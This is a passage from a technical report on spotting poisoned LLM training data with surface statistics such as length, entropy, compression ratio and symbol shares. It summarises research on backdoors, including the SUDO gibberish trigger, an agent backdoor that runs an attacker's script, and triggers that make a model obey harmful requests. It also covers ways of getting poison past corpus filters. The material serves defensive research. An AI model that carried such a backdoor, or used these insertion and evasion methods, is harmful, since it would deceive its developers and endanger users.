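# Statistical features that separate poisoned training data from clean data

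## Poisoned training data and how a detection feature is scored

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is trained on billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from people the developer has never met. No staff could read all this text, but a program can compute a few numbers for every document, such as its length or the fraction of its characters that are symbols, and set aside the documents with odd values. These numbers are called surface features because they are computed from characters or markup without judging meaning. They take very little computation, even over a whole corpus. How well they separate poisoned text from clean text varies a great deal, depending on what traces the poison leaves in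 the characters or markup.

### How outside text gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text, mainly web pages and code. Fine-tuning then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using a much smaller set of chosen examples, often conversations.

Most pretraining text begins as a web crawl, in which a program follows links and stores the pages it finds. Three well-known training corpora (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) draw on crawls published by the non-profit Common Crawl, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). Software called a curation pipeline then turns the crawl into a corpus by extracting the text from each page, filtering out what looks like junk and removing duplicates.

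*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could reliably get content into a training dataset collected from the web. The first works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, where each user downloads the content separately. When a listed domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve new content to every later user. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The second works on Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so a vandal who edits an article minutes before its turn gets the edit into the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it immediately afterwards. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates from this that tampering with Wikipedia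 alone could poison up to 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model.

Comment sections give attackers more pages to target. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, not on live sites, and ran the result through the pipeline of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed every filter. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus must try roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker who skips pages without comments would need only about 6,300 by the same calculation, if the sites accepted the comments.

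Poisoned code can enter training data by a similar route, since anyone can publish a repository. *Anti-AI in the Wild* covers tools such as Slopinator, which generates repositories, and Poison Fountain, which serves false content to crawlers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists ways to poison a model at later stages, including through human-feedback data (ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer) and shared adapters (small files of add-on weights that users download and merge into a model). A poisoned adapter alters the model without going through the training data, so no document feature could reveal it.

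### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In text, a trigger may be a specific token, a sentence or a writing style, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The payload is the part of a poisoned document that teaches the unwanted behaviour, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the malicious command that the finished model emits.

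Some poison has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained models on made-up dialogues that always favored one product over its rival or always got a certain fact wrong, and the resulting bias could affect any user who asked about the subject. Backdoors are narrower and harder to notice. The models they trained to produce gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones when the trigger was absent, so they would have passed ordinary testing. This is a good reason to look for poison in the data before training.

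### The 250-document experiment

The best-known method for making poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses a denial-of-service attack from Zhang and colleagues, which aims to make the model produce nonsense after a trigger. Someone might put such a trigger on a website to make models useless for reading it.

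Souly and colleagues built each poisoned document from the opening of a real document in the Pile, an open text collection, cut at a random length between 0 and 1,000 characters. They appended the trigger, which Anthropic, a partner in the study, gives as the word SUDO in angle brackets. Then they added the payload, 400 to 900 tokens each drawn at random from the whole vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One example opens with a normal sentence about phosphate uptake in plant cells, then changes to fragments of many languages mixed with symbols.

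The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, about twice what the recipe would suggest. A plausible reason is that the random fragments came from a different tokenizer, and the one used in training split them into smaller pieces.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the corpus ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made the smallest corpus 6 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and trained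 each version with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly damaged. The experiment used perplexity to judge the model's output, which is a separate use from detecting poisoned documents.

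The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model by the end of training, and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500, the four sizes behaved almost identically, with final increases between about 355 and 460. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus.

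The same pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model, Pythia, on texts in which a trigger of three Latin-sounding words came before 300 tokens of German translation, and the model learned to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues say nobody has studied this route well.

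However, the figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, measured straight after pretraining. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models further on correct behaviour, the backdoor in Pythia almost vanished, and 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened one in GPT-3.5-turbo. But Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived their fine-tuning even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens.

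Hu and colleagues tried a harder attack. The target was a model that works in a computer's command line, and it had to download and run an attacker's script whenever the trigger appeared, even after full clean fine-tuning. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, on models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With around half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the script at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with their better trigger. So the number of poisoned documents a detector has to find ranges from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands, depending on what the attacker wants.

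### Five kinds of poison and what each should change

Gibberish of the Souly type should be the easiest poison to detect. A few characters, such as the space and the letter e, make up much of English prose but not of random text. Gibberish should therefore raise a document's character entropy, the average information per character in bits, computed from how often each character occurs. It should also raise the symbol share (the fraction of characters that are not letters, digits or spaces) and the non-ASCII share (the fraction outside the 128 basic Latin codes). Perplexity should rise most. The Souly documents begin with up to 1,000 characters of real prose, which should bring all these measures slightly closer to normal. Zhang and colleagues used even cruder gibberish: the assistant in a made-up chat replies with 256 bytes of random Unicode, the standard that gives every character in every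 script a number.

An odd trigger string inside otherwise normal text is much harder to detect in a document-wide average. One trigger used by Hu and colleagues is a run of ten half-width Japanese full stops in ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a software change. In a 3,000-character document, those ten characters raise the non-ASCII share by a third of a percentage point and should hardly change entropy or length. Such a trigger should instead show up locally, as a rare code point or a sudden peak in perplexity. Even this local signal disappears when the trigger is ordinary text, as with the stronger trigger in the same experiments, which was any file path containing the word "anthropic".

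Concealed text relies on a difference between what a person sees and what a program stores. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements loaded by scripts appear on a visitor's screen but are missing from the page source that Common Crawl saves. An attacker would use the reverse case, where text is in the source but not visible on the screen. The page's styling can hide whole passages, and invisible characters are Unicode code points that display nothing but remain in the text a model reads. The features to watch are counts of these passages and characters. If the concealed words are plain English, entropy and symbol share should not change.

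Fluent false content probably doesn't change the character features. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words and used well-formed sentences to argue, for example, that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus. Such a comment is also a small part of a long page, so even an unusual one would barely affect the page's averages. Perplexity might fall if a language model wrote the text or the attacker reused a template.

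The last type of poisoned data is ordinary wording with a slight slant, which should not change any surface feature. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used lists of numbers containing no German words to teach a model to answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned Michael.

These are predictions, and researchers who build such attacks have made similar ones. Zhang and colleagues expected that perplexity filters might catch gibberish and that their false-belief dialogues would probably pass most filters, but they did not test this. Hu and colleagues likewise argue, without a test, that their prose gives filters little to detect. Souly and colleagues warn that real-world text is full of anomalies, so a detector that looks for them will also flag many clean documents. The German-switching poison falls between the kinds. Its trigger is odd but made of plain letters,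 and the characters in fluent German differ from those in English by little more than umlauts.

### Scoring a feature

Testing a feature requires a set of documents whose status is known, usually clean text plus poison that the researchers made themselves. Suppose a detector flags every document whose symbol share exceeds some threshold, and a test on 1,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean documents gives these invented counts:

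| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, 800 out of 1,250, or 64%. Changing the mix of poisoned and clean documents changes precision but neither rate. With 1,000 clean documents instead of 9,000, precision would be 94%. In a real corpus, where poison is far rarer than in any such test, precision can drop close to zero.

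All three numbers depend on the threshold. A stricter one lowers both rates together, which makes it awkward to compare features that different researchers tested at different thresholds. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the choice. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold sweeps from strict to lax, and the area under it equals the probability that a random poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting half:

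AUROC = P(poisoned score > clean score) + ½ P(scores equal)

For example, suppose three poisoned documents have symbol shares of 9%, 7% and 3%, and three clean ones have 5%, 4% and 2%. There are nine ways to pair a poisoned document with a clean one, and the poisoned document has the higher share in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

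A feature with an AUROC well below 0.5 can still be useful if its direction is reversed. For example, a detector might treat high character entropy as suspicious when the poison is one short sentence pasted over and over, which uses fewer distinct characters than a normal page. An AUROC of 0.1 would mean that the clean document has the higher entropy in about nine out of ten pairs of one clean and one poisoned document. Treating low entropy as suspicious instead would raise the AUROC to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

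An AUROC slightly below 0.5 may just be noise if the test is small. With 50 poisoned and 50 clean documents, a feature that carries no information will give AUROCs scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so chance could easily produce 0.45 but almost never 0.1. A researcher who reverses a feature should test the reversed version on fresh documents, because choosing the direction after seeing the results guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5.

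Reversing a feature also fails when different poisons push it in opposite directions. If half of the poisoned documents have higher entropy than every clean one and the other half have lower entropy than every clean one, the AUROC is 0.5, even though two thresholds, one at each end, would separate all the poisoned documents from the clean ones. An AUROC measures how well one feature detects one kind of poison, so a high AUROC on random tokens doesn't show that the feature can detect fluent false statements.

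A feature can also be more useful than a middling AUROC suggests. For example, a feature might rank 20% of the poisoned documents above every clean document and sort the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC would be only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, but a developer could use it to delete that 20% without losing any clean documents. For filtering a corpus, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is often more useful than AUROC, where researchers report it.

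## Document length and character entropy

Almost every corpus filter has a length rule, and security researchers have long used entropy to find hidden code. However, searches of arXiv found no study that reports an AUROC or a detection rate for length or raw character entropy on poisoned training text. How well the two features detect poisoned text must therefore mostly be inferred from how they are calculated and from results on malware, phishing emails and machine-written text.

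### Length rules in corpus filters

The most widely copied length rule comes from DeepMind's filters for Gopher, a language model announced in 2021. The rule keeps a document only if it has between 50 and 100,000 words, and a second rule requires the average word length to be between 3 and 10 characters. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for web text, still uses all four limits, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses the same word-count limits.

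Filters for languages with less text online can be more lenient. The Persian corpus *Matina* (2025) drops documents under 30 words, and the Pashto corpus *PashtoCorp* (2026) drops only those under 10. *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual corpus of text and images, keeps any document above 100 bytes, which is about 17 English words.

The share of data these rules remove depends on whether it is counted in documents or tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the model trained on Dolma 3, reports that length filters removed about 40% of the pages in the raw web pool. In the Blu-WERP pipeline, the 50-word minimum removed 0.63% of the tokens and the 100,000-word maximum removed 1.95%. The two pipelines differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably arises because a 20-word page counts as a whole document and contains hardly any tokens. Because so many raw pages fail a length filter, a page that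 fails is almost certainly a stub, a menu or an error message rather than poison.

### How long poisoned documents are

The random-token documents of Souly and colleagues have an ordinary length. They average 1,680 tokens, and in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese web pages, over 90% of documents have fewer than 4,000. (The comparison is rough, since different tokenizers cut text differently.)

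Poisoned documents should also pass the Gopher word-count rule. The longest document the recipe allows has 1,000 characters of real text and 900 random tokens, which can't come to much more than a thousand words. The shortest has 400 random tokens and almost no real text. It reaches the 50-word minimum if one token in eight starts with a space, and in vocabularies of this kind far more do. The rule on average word length is more likely to catch them, because a random token that doesn't start with a space joins onto the one before it, which should make the "words" in gibberish longer than those in prose. Whether the average exceeds the 10-character limit depends on how many tokens start with a space and how long the tokens are.

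The closest thing to a measurement of these features comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which compares how often the Gopher rules accept documents from published poisoning attacks with how often they accept the clean originals. The rules accepted a larger share of the poisoned documents, which is the opposite of what a detector needs. The difference was 8.3 to 10.0 percentage points for TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-completion models, and 0.5 to 5.3 points for an attack that teaches a chatbot to answer harmful requests after the trigger SUDO. The paper's explanation is that the attacks make short documents longer, or replace a brief refusal with a full answer, so fewer documents look like junk.

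This is weak evidence about length itself. TrojanPuzzle had 60 pairs of files per variant, so the difference is five or six files each time, and the Gopher rules also check symbols and common words. But it shows that a rule against short documents can slightly favor poison.

Poisoned documents can also be longer than typical clean ones. The median code file from Poison Fountain has 130 lines, compared with 66 in The Stack, a corpus of real source code. A detector that flagged long files would probably do better than chance here, but it would also flag many genuine files, and Poison Fountain's operator could remove the signal by generating shorter files.

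The measured length of a page depends on the program that extracts its text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested pages from Iocaine, a tool that answers crawlers with generated pages of titles and links. The median Iocaine page had 0 characters after one extractor, 1,050 after another and 1,277 when the program kept the full page. A length threshold tuned on one pipeline may therefore be wrong for another.

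Length is useless for detecting poison inserted into a longer genuine page. A typical comment from Graf and colleagues' experiment has under 40 words and would fail the 50-word minimum on its own, but the filter counts the words of the whole page. Adding the comment to a 1,000-word article gives about 1,040 words, which is as common a length among clean articles as 1,000. Genuine pages that pass the Gopher rule can differ in length by a factor of 2,000, so no threshold could pick out a 4% change. Replacing an existing comment, as Graf and colleagues did, changes the length even less. A developer could notice the addition only by comparing the page with an earlier copy.

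### Computing character entropy

Character entropy depends on what a document contains and not on how much of it there is, at least for long documents. Let p be the share of the document's characters that are a given character. The formula, from Claude Shannon's information theory, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the distinct characters. The term −log₂ p is the information in one occurrence of a character, so rare characters carry more of it, and H is the average over the document. The string "abababcd" works out like this:

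| Character | Count | p | −log₂ p | p × (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.375 | 1.415 | 0.531 |
| b | 3 | 0.375 | 1.415 | 0.531 |
| c | 1 | 0.125 | 3.000 | 0.375 |
| d | 1 | 0.125 | 3.000 | 0.375 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | | 1.81 |

The entropy is 1.81 bits per character. A string of one repeated character has an entropy of 0. A string with K distinct characters has a maximum entropy of log₂ K, reached when all of them are equally common, so the maximum for four characters is 2 bits.

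The formula uses only the character counts, so order doesn't affect the result. Shuffling the string into "bacabdba" leaves H at 1.81 bits. An English page with its letters scrambled is unreadable but has the same entropy as the original.

This matters for text from a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words followed the previous one or two in some source text. Nepenthes, another tool that feeds crawlers endless generated pages, works this way. Its output makes no sense beyond a few words, but it uses words in roughly the same proportions as its source, so its character entropy should be close to the source's.

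The random-token poison should have high entropy because its tokens contain characters from many scripts, not because their order is random. If an attacker made gibberish by shuffling ordinary English, the character entropy would not change, and this feature could not be used to detect the poison.

### Reference values

Repetition alone doesn't lower character entropy. The eight characters of "buy now " (with a space at the end) have an entropy of 2.75 bits, and a page that repeats them a thousand times has the same entropy. The value is low only because the phrase uses seven distinct characters. A longer repeated sentence would have an entropy closer to that of normal prose.

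Inventive HQ's web tool *Entropy Analyzer* gives a range of 4.0 to 4.7 bits for English prose. In *Using Entropy to Identify Obfuscated Malicious Code*, Veracode measured 4.179 for one paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a pseudo-Latin filler text. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of 4.7 for English text. That number is also log₂ 26, the entropy of 26 equally common letters, so it may be the theoretical maximum for letters rather than an average of real texts.

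Source code has no good reference value for character entropy. Inventive HQ gives a single range of 3.0 to 6.0 bits for code, HTML and data tables, and describes its ranges as customary, not a formal standard. A wide range is plausible because brackets, digits and capital letters raise the entropy of code, while long runs of spaces lower it.

Base64 represents arbitrary data with 64 printable characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character, apart from a negligible contribution from the padding sign. Encoding Veracode's paragraph in Base64 raised its entropy from 4.179 to 5.320 bits. The entropy stayed below 6 because the bytes of ordinary text follow strong patterns, some of which survive the encoding.

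| Text or data | Entropy (bits) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One repeated character | 0 | calculation |
| "buy now " repeated | 2.75 | calculation |
| "Lorem ipsum" paragraph | 4.18 | Veracode |
| Plain text | 4.0–4.7 | Inventive HQ |
| Source code, HTML, data tables | 3.0–6.0 | Inventive HQ |
| The "Lorem ipsum" paragraph in base64 | 5.32 | Veracode |
| Any base64 | at most 6 | calculation |
| Machine code for x86 processors | 6.2 ± 0.3 | Mantovani and colleagues |
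| Any data, counted in bytes | at most 8 | calculation |

These values don't apply to every language. Chinese prose uses thousands of different characters, so the character entropy of an ordinary Chinese page is well above 6 bits. A threshold suited to English would flag nearly all ordinary Chinese pages, so a developer would have to set a separate threshold for each language.

Some filters use a crude substitute for an entropy test. The *mOSCAR* pipeline discards any text in which a single character makes up more than 33% of the total. This removes a row of dashes but not a repeated "buy now ", because its most common character, the space, makes up only 25%.

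### Why short documents score too low

The formula needs the true probability of each character, and a program has only the frequencies in the document at hand. In a short document, some characters fail to occur and others occur too often by chance. Both effects make the frequencies look more uneven than they really are, so the estimate comes out too low. For a document of N characters from a source that uses K distinct ones, the average shortfall is about

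(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With K = 60, a reasonable value for English with capitals, digits and punctuation, the shortfall is 0.21 bits at 200 characters and 0.01 bits at 5,000. A short comment and a long article by the same writer would therefore differ by about 0.2 bits because of length alone, compared with a total range of 0.7 bits for plain text in Inventive HQ's figures.

A test that compared long poisoned documents with short clean ones would therefore partly measure length. Researchers can avoid this by matching the two sets for length or by scoring a fixed-size window from each document. They can also add the shortfall back, using the number of distinct characters in the document as K.

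The formula is an approximation that fails when K is at least N, as it may be for gibberish that mixes many scripts. Whatever the value of K, a document of N characters can't score above log₂ N, which it reaches only if no character repeats. A 200-character document therefore can't score above about 7.6 bits.

### Compression ratio

Other features use the same idea of information per character but do respond to order and repetition. The simplest is the compression ratio. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, define it with the standard compression program gzip:

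R = compressed size in bytes / original size in bytes

gzip replaces a string that has recently occurred with a short pointer back to it, and then gives common symbols shorter codes. A low ratio therefore means that the text repeats itself or has very uneven character frequencies. A 1,000-character paragraph pasted 100 times has the same character entropy as a single copy, but its ratio drops from around a half to about 1%.

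Hadad and colleagues showed that word order affects how well text compresses. They made 1,000 documents by drawing 479 words at random from a vocabulary, and another 1,000 by drawing words in proportion to how often they occur in real texts. Both sets compressed worse than human or machine-written prose, even though the proportional set contains roughly the same words as real prose and so should have about normal character entropy. Random-token poison should also compress poorly because its tokens are in random order, although these experiments did not test for poison.

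The gzip compression ratio depends on document length, because a longer text has more earlier material for gzip to refer back to. Hadad and colleagues therefore compared only documents of 466 to 489 words. To remove much of this length effect, they also suggest shuffling the words within each sentence, compressing the text again and taking the difference between the two ratios. The original and the shuffled copy have the same length and the same characters, so the difference measures word order alone. It should be close to zero for text that was already in random order, which makes it a natural test for scrambled text that raw character entropy can't detect.

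The compression ratio is much less useful for fluent text. Hadad and colleagues found that continuations by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models compressed better than human ones, especially after about 20 sentences. But posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, compressed slightly worse than posts from Reddit. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) also reports that machine text compressed worse, with an average ratio of 0.587 ± 0.04, compared with 0.541 ± 0.03 for human text. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. Under the same assumptions, a detector that treated better compression as a sign of machine text, based on the GPT-4o results, would have scored about 0.18 on these texts.

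Combining features helps somewhat. Hadad and colleagues trained a classifier on compression measures, normalized character entropy and a few word statistics, and it distinguished human from machine text with 93% accuracy. But the corpus has six machine continuations for each human one, so always answering "machine" would be right about 86% of the time. Machine-written text also isn't the same as poison, since a web corpus from 2026 contains a great deal of harmless text from language models, and an attacker can write poison by hand.

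### N-gram entropy

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters or words. N-gram entropy applies Shannon's formula to the frequencies of these runs instead of single characters. The string "abababcd" contains seven pairs of neighboring characters: "ab" three times, "ba" twice, and "bc" and "cd" once each. Their entropy is 1.84 bits. The shuffled version "bacabdba" has the same character entropy, but its pair entropy is higher, at 2.52 bits, because only "ba" occurs twice and the other five pairs occur once each.

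The drawback of measuring pairs is a larger error on short documents, because there are many more possible pairs than characters. For a writer who uses 60 characters and 600 different pairs, a 1,000-character document has a shortfall of 0.04 bits for single characters and 0.43 bits for pairs, according to the shortfall formula. Runs of three or more characters require even longer documents.

Corpus builders more often count repeated word sequences directly. The repetition filter in *FLUX* rejects a document if its most common two-word sequence accounts for more than 20% of the characters, or if repeated ten-word sequences account for more than 10%. Some corpus work does measure entropy over units larger than single characters. *Mecellem Models* (2026), for example, uses the entropy of word endings as one sign of quality in Turkish text.

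*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) presents the tested poison-detection method closest to n-gram entropy. The method trains a small n-gram model on a few clean code samples, uses it to find candidate triggers that make code look unnatural, and then cleans the dataset. N-gram entropy measures variety within a single document, whereas this method compares each sample with known clean code, so even a short trigger can stand out as a sequence that clean code never contains.

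### Entropy in malware detection

Entropy became a standard tool in security because of packing. Malware authors compress or encrypt a program so that scanners can't read its code, and attach a short routine that restores the code when the program runs. Compressed and encrypted bytes look almost random, with entropy near the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while normal machine code averages about 6.2. Mantovani and colleagues report that common tools use 7.0 as the threshold between the two.

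Early detectors used the average entropy of the whole file. Researchers soon switched to computing entropy for each section of a program, or for a window sliding over its bytes, because a whole-file average can hide a small encrypted part. Mantovani and colleagues cite one study that reached 99% accuracy with section entropy.

Malware authors adapted by keeping the entropy of their encrypted data low. Samples of the Zeus family, for example, padded the data with repeated bytes. A simple cipher also keeps entropy low if its key is short enough. Mantovani and colleagues encrypted the code of 1,000 Windows programs by combining it with a repeating random key. A one-byte key left the entropy unchanged, since it only swaps each byte value for another. A two-byte key raised the average from 6.2 to 6.7, and a three-byte key raised it to 7.0.

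To find out how common such evasion is, they collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs in which the whole file and every section had entropy below 7.0. Over 30% were packed. Classifiers trained on all the features that earlier work had proposed for analyzing programs without running them couldn't reliably identify the packed programs either. An attacker who poisons training data can compute entropy as easily as a developer can, so there is little reason to expect a fixed threshold to stay effective longer against poisoned data.

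Entropy has also helped detect malicious documents. In *Capturing the symptoms of malicious code in electronic documents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) tested it on 5,344 malicious and 5,037 clean Office and PDF files. They cut each file into 256-byte blocks and computed the entropy of each block. A classifier that used six summary numbers, including the mean, the maximum and the share of blocks above 7.0, had a true-positive rate of 87.28% and a precision of 88.80%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 12%. Adding features that describe how entropy changes along the file raised the true-positive rate to 96.00% and lowered the false-positive rate to about 3%.

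Those files contained embedded programs, often encrypted. There is little reason to expect similar rates on training text, because a curation pipeline extracts the readable text and discards the embedded objects that made these documents detectable. Even in malicious-document detection, entropy now tends to be one feature among many. *PDFInspect* (Sharmila and Tiwari, 2026) includes it in a set of 170 features for detecting malicious PDFs. Its best classifier reached 99.3% accuracy, but the paper gives no separate score for entropy.

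### Random strings in phishing emails

Phishing emails are closer to training data because they are mostly text and markup. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, inspected 386 phishing emails that users in France had reported during 2024. They found that 58 of them, or 15.06% by their count, contained long strings of random characters that the recipient couldn't see. They suspect the senders want to disturb statistics that filters rely on, such as character frequencies, n-grams and entropy. The strings often have no spaces, so a filter may also treat each one as a very long word.

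This is a hypothesis about motive, and Dalmiere and colleagues did not test it by removing the strings and refiltering the emails. If they are right, the senders are willing to raise an email's entropy to confuse a classifier, which is the reverse of what the Zeus authors did. A detector that treated high entropy as suspicious could still catch such emails. Base64 text, which has higher entropy than prose, occurred in 31.17% of the emails and was associated with lower scores from the spam filter SpamAssassin, which suggests that spam filters don't always treat high entropy as suspicious. Base64 also has many legitimate uses in email.

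### A short payload in a long page

The most useful lesson from malware detection for training data is probably to measure entropy over windows instead of whole files. Suppose an attacker replaces 300 characters (5%) of a 6,000-character English page with base64, and the page originally had an entropy of 4.3 bits per character. Even if the base64 reaches its maximum of 6 bits, the page's entropy rises by only 0.09 to 0.37 bits, depending on how many characters the payload and the prose have in common. The new entropy is at most 4.67 bits, which is still within the normal range for plain text.

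A 256-character window that slides along the page would at some point contain only the payload, and its score would stand out from the prose on either side. All windows have the same length, so the error on short texts affects clean prose about equally in each one. However, scoring many windows per page makes false alarms more likely. A clean 6,000-character page has more than 5,000 window positions, and a long web address, a product code or a list of chemical formulas could push one of them over the threshold. A developer would have to set the threshold from the highest window score of each clean page, not from typical window scores.

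## Share of symbols and non-ASCII characters

The symbol share is the fraction of a document's characters that are not letters, digits or spaces, and the non-ASCII share is the fraction outside the 128 basic Latin codes. Both ratios are simpler than character entropy and, unlike it, depend on which characters occur. Entropy would stay the same if a program swapped every letter on a page for a different symbol, one for one.

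The symbol share and the non-ASCII share overlap only partly. A percent sign raises only the symbol share, the letter é raises only the non-ASCII share, and an emoji or a curly quotation mark raises both.

### Characters, bytes and words

Both ratios change if a program counts bytes or words instead of characters. UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, stores an ASCII character in one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter in two, a Hindi or Chinese character in three and most emoji in four. Take these four texts:

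- English: "The train leaves at nine."
- Hindi: "यह किताब अच्छी है।" ("This book is good.")
- Code: `total += price[i] * 2;`
- Post: "Great game today 🎉🎉"

In the word columns below, a word counts if it contains at least one symbol or one non-ASCII character.

| Text | Symbols, by character | Symbols, by byte | Symbols, by word | Non-ASCII, by character | Non-ASCII, by byte | Non-ASCII, by word |
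|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1/25 = 4% | 1/25 = 4% | 1/5 = 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hindi | 1/18 = 6% | 3/48 = 6% | 1/4 = 25% | 15/18 = 83% | 45/48 = 94% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Code | 6/22 = 27% | 6/22 = 27% | 4/5 = 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Post | 2/19 = 11% | 8/25 = 32% | 1/4 = 25% | 2/19 = 11% | 8/25 = 32% | 1/4 = 25% |

Counting bytes triples the weight of the emoji, and counting words triples the symbol share of the code, so a threshold can't be interpreted without its unit.

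The symbol share also depends on how a letter is defined. Unicode classes many Hindi vowel signs as marks, not letters, and Python's standard test for letters rejects them. A program that relied on this test would count five marks and the final stop as symbols. The Hindi sentence would then have a symbol share of 6/18, or 33%, higher than that of the line of code.

### Symbol rules in corpus pipelines

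Two of the best-known symbol rules come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, which also gives the 50-word minimum. The first removes a document if it has more than 0.1 hash signs or more than 0.1 ellipses per word. The second removes a document if fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter.

Despite its name, the "symbol-to-word ratio" in the first rule counts only hash signs and ellipses. A 1,000-word page can pass with 100 hash signs, 100 ellipses and any number of brackets, percent signs and emoji. The line of code above scores 0 on this ratio, although more than a quarter of its characters are symbols. It would fail the second rule, since only two of its five words contain a letter. The post would also fail the second rule, with letters in three of its four words.

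Other pipelines have copied or loosened these rules. NVIDIA's documentation page for its data-cleaning toolkit, *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*, lists both rules with their original values. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a bilingual model, allows up to 0.5 symbols per word and up to 40% of words without a letter. *FLUX* keeps the Gopher values and also limits non-alphanumeric characters to 25% of all characters, digits to 15% and parentheses to 10%.

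Data-Juicer, an open-source toolkit for cleaning training data, has a filter that uses a ratio closer to the symbol share. The filter divides the number of special characters by the length of the text and by default keeps texts with a ratio between 0.0 and 0.25, according to *data_juicer.ops.filter.special_characters_filter module*. *Steel-LLM* (2025), which describes a mainly Chinese-language model, reports using the same range.

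Alibaba Cloud's *LLM-Special Characters Ratio Filter (DLC)*, which documents a filter with the same formula, lists punctuation, digits, whitespace, emoji and other Unicode symbols as special characters. By this count, the English sentence scores 5/25, or 20%, because of its four spaces. The post scores 5/19, or 26%, and fails the filter. The code scores 50%.

The training data for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, went through a similar filter. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which documents that data, describes a list of special characters, including emoji, and a maximum ratio, but doesn't give the maximum. The filter's code looks up a separate cutoff for each language. The pipeline removes links, non-printing characters and very long words before computing the ratio, so some suspicious strings are not counted. Baidu's *Source code for qianfan.dataset.local_data_operators.check_special_characters*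 (2023) implements the same formula, with cutoffs for specific languages and a default of 0.40 for the rest.

| Pipeline | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
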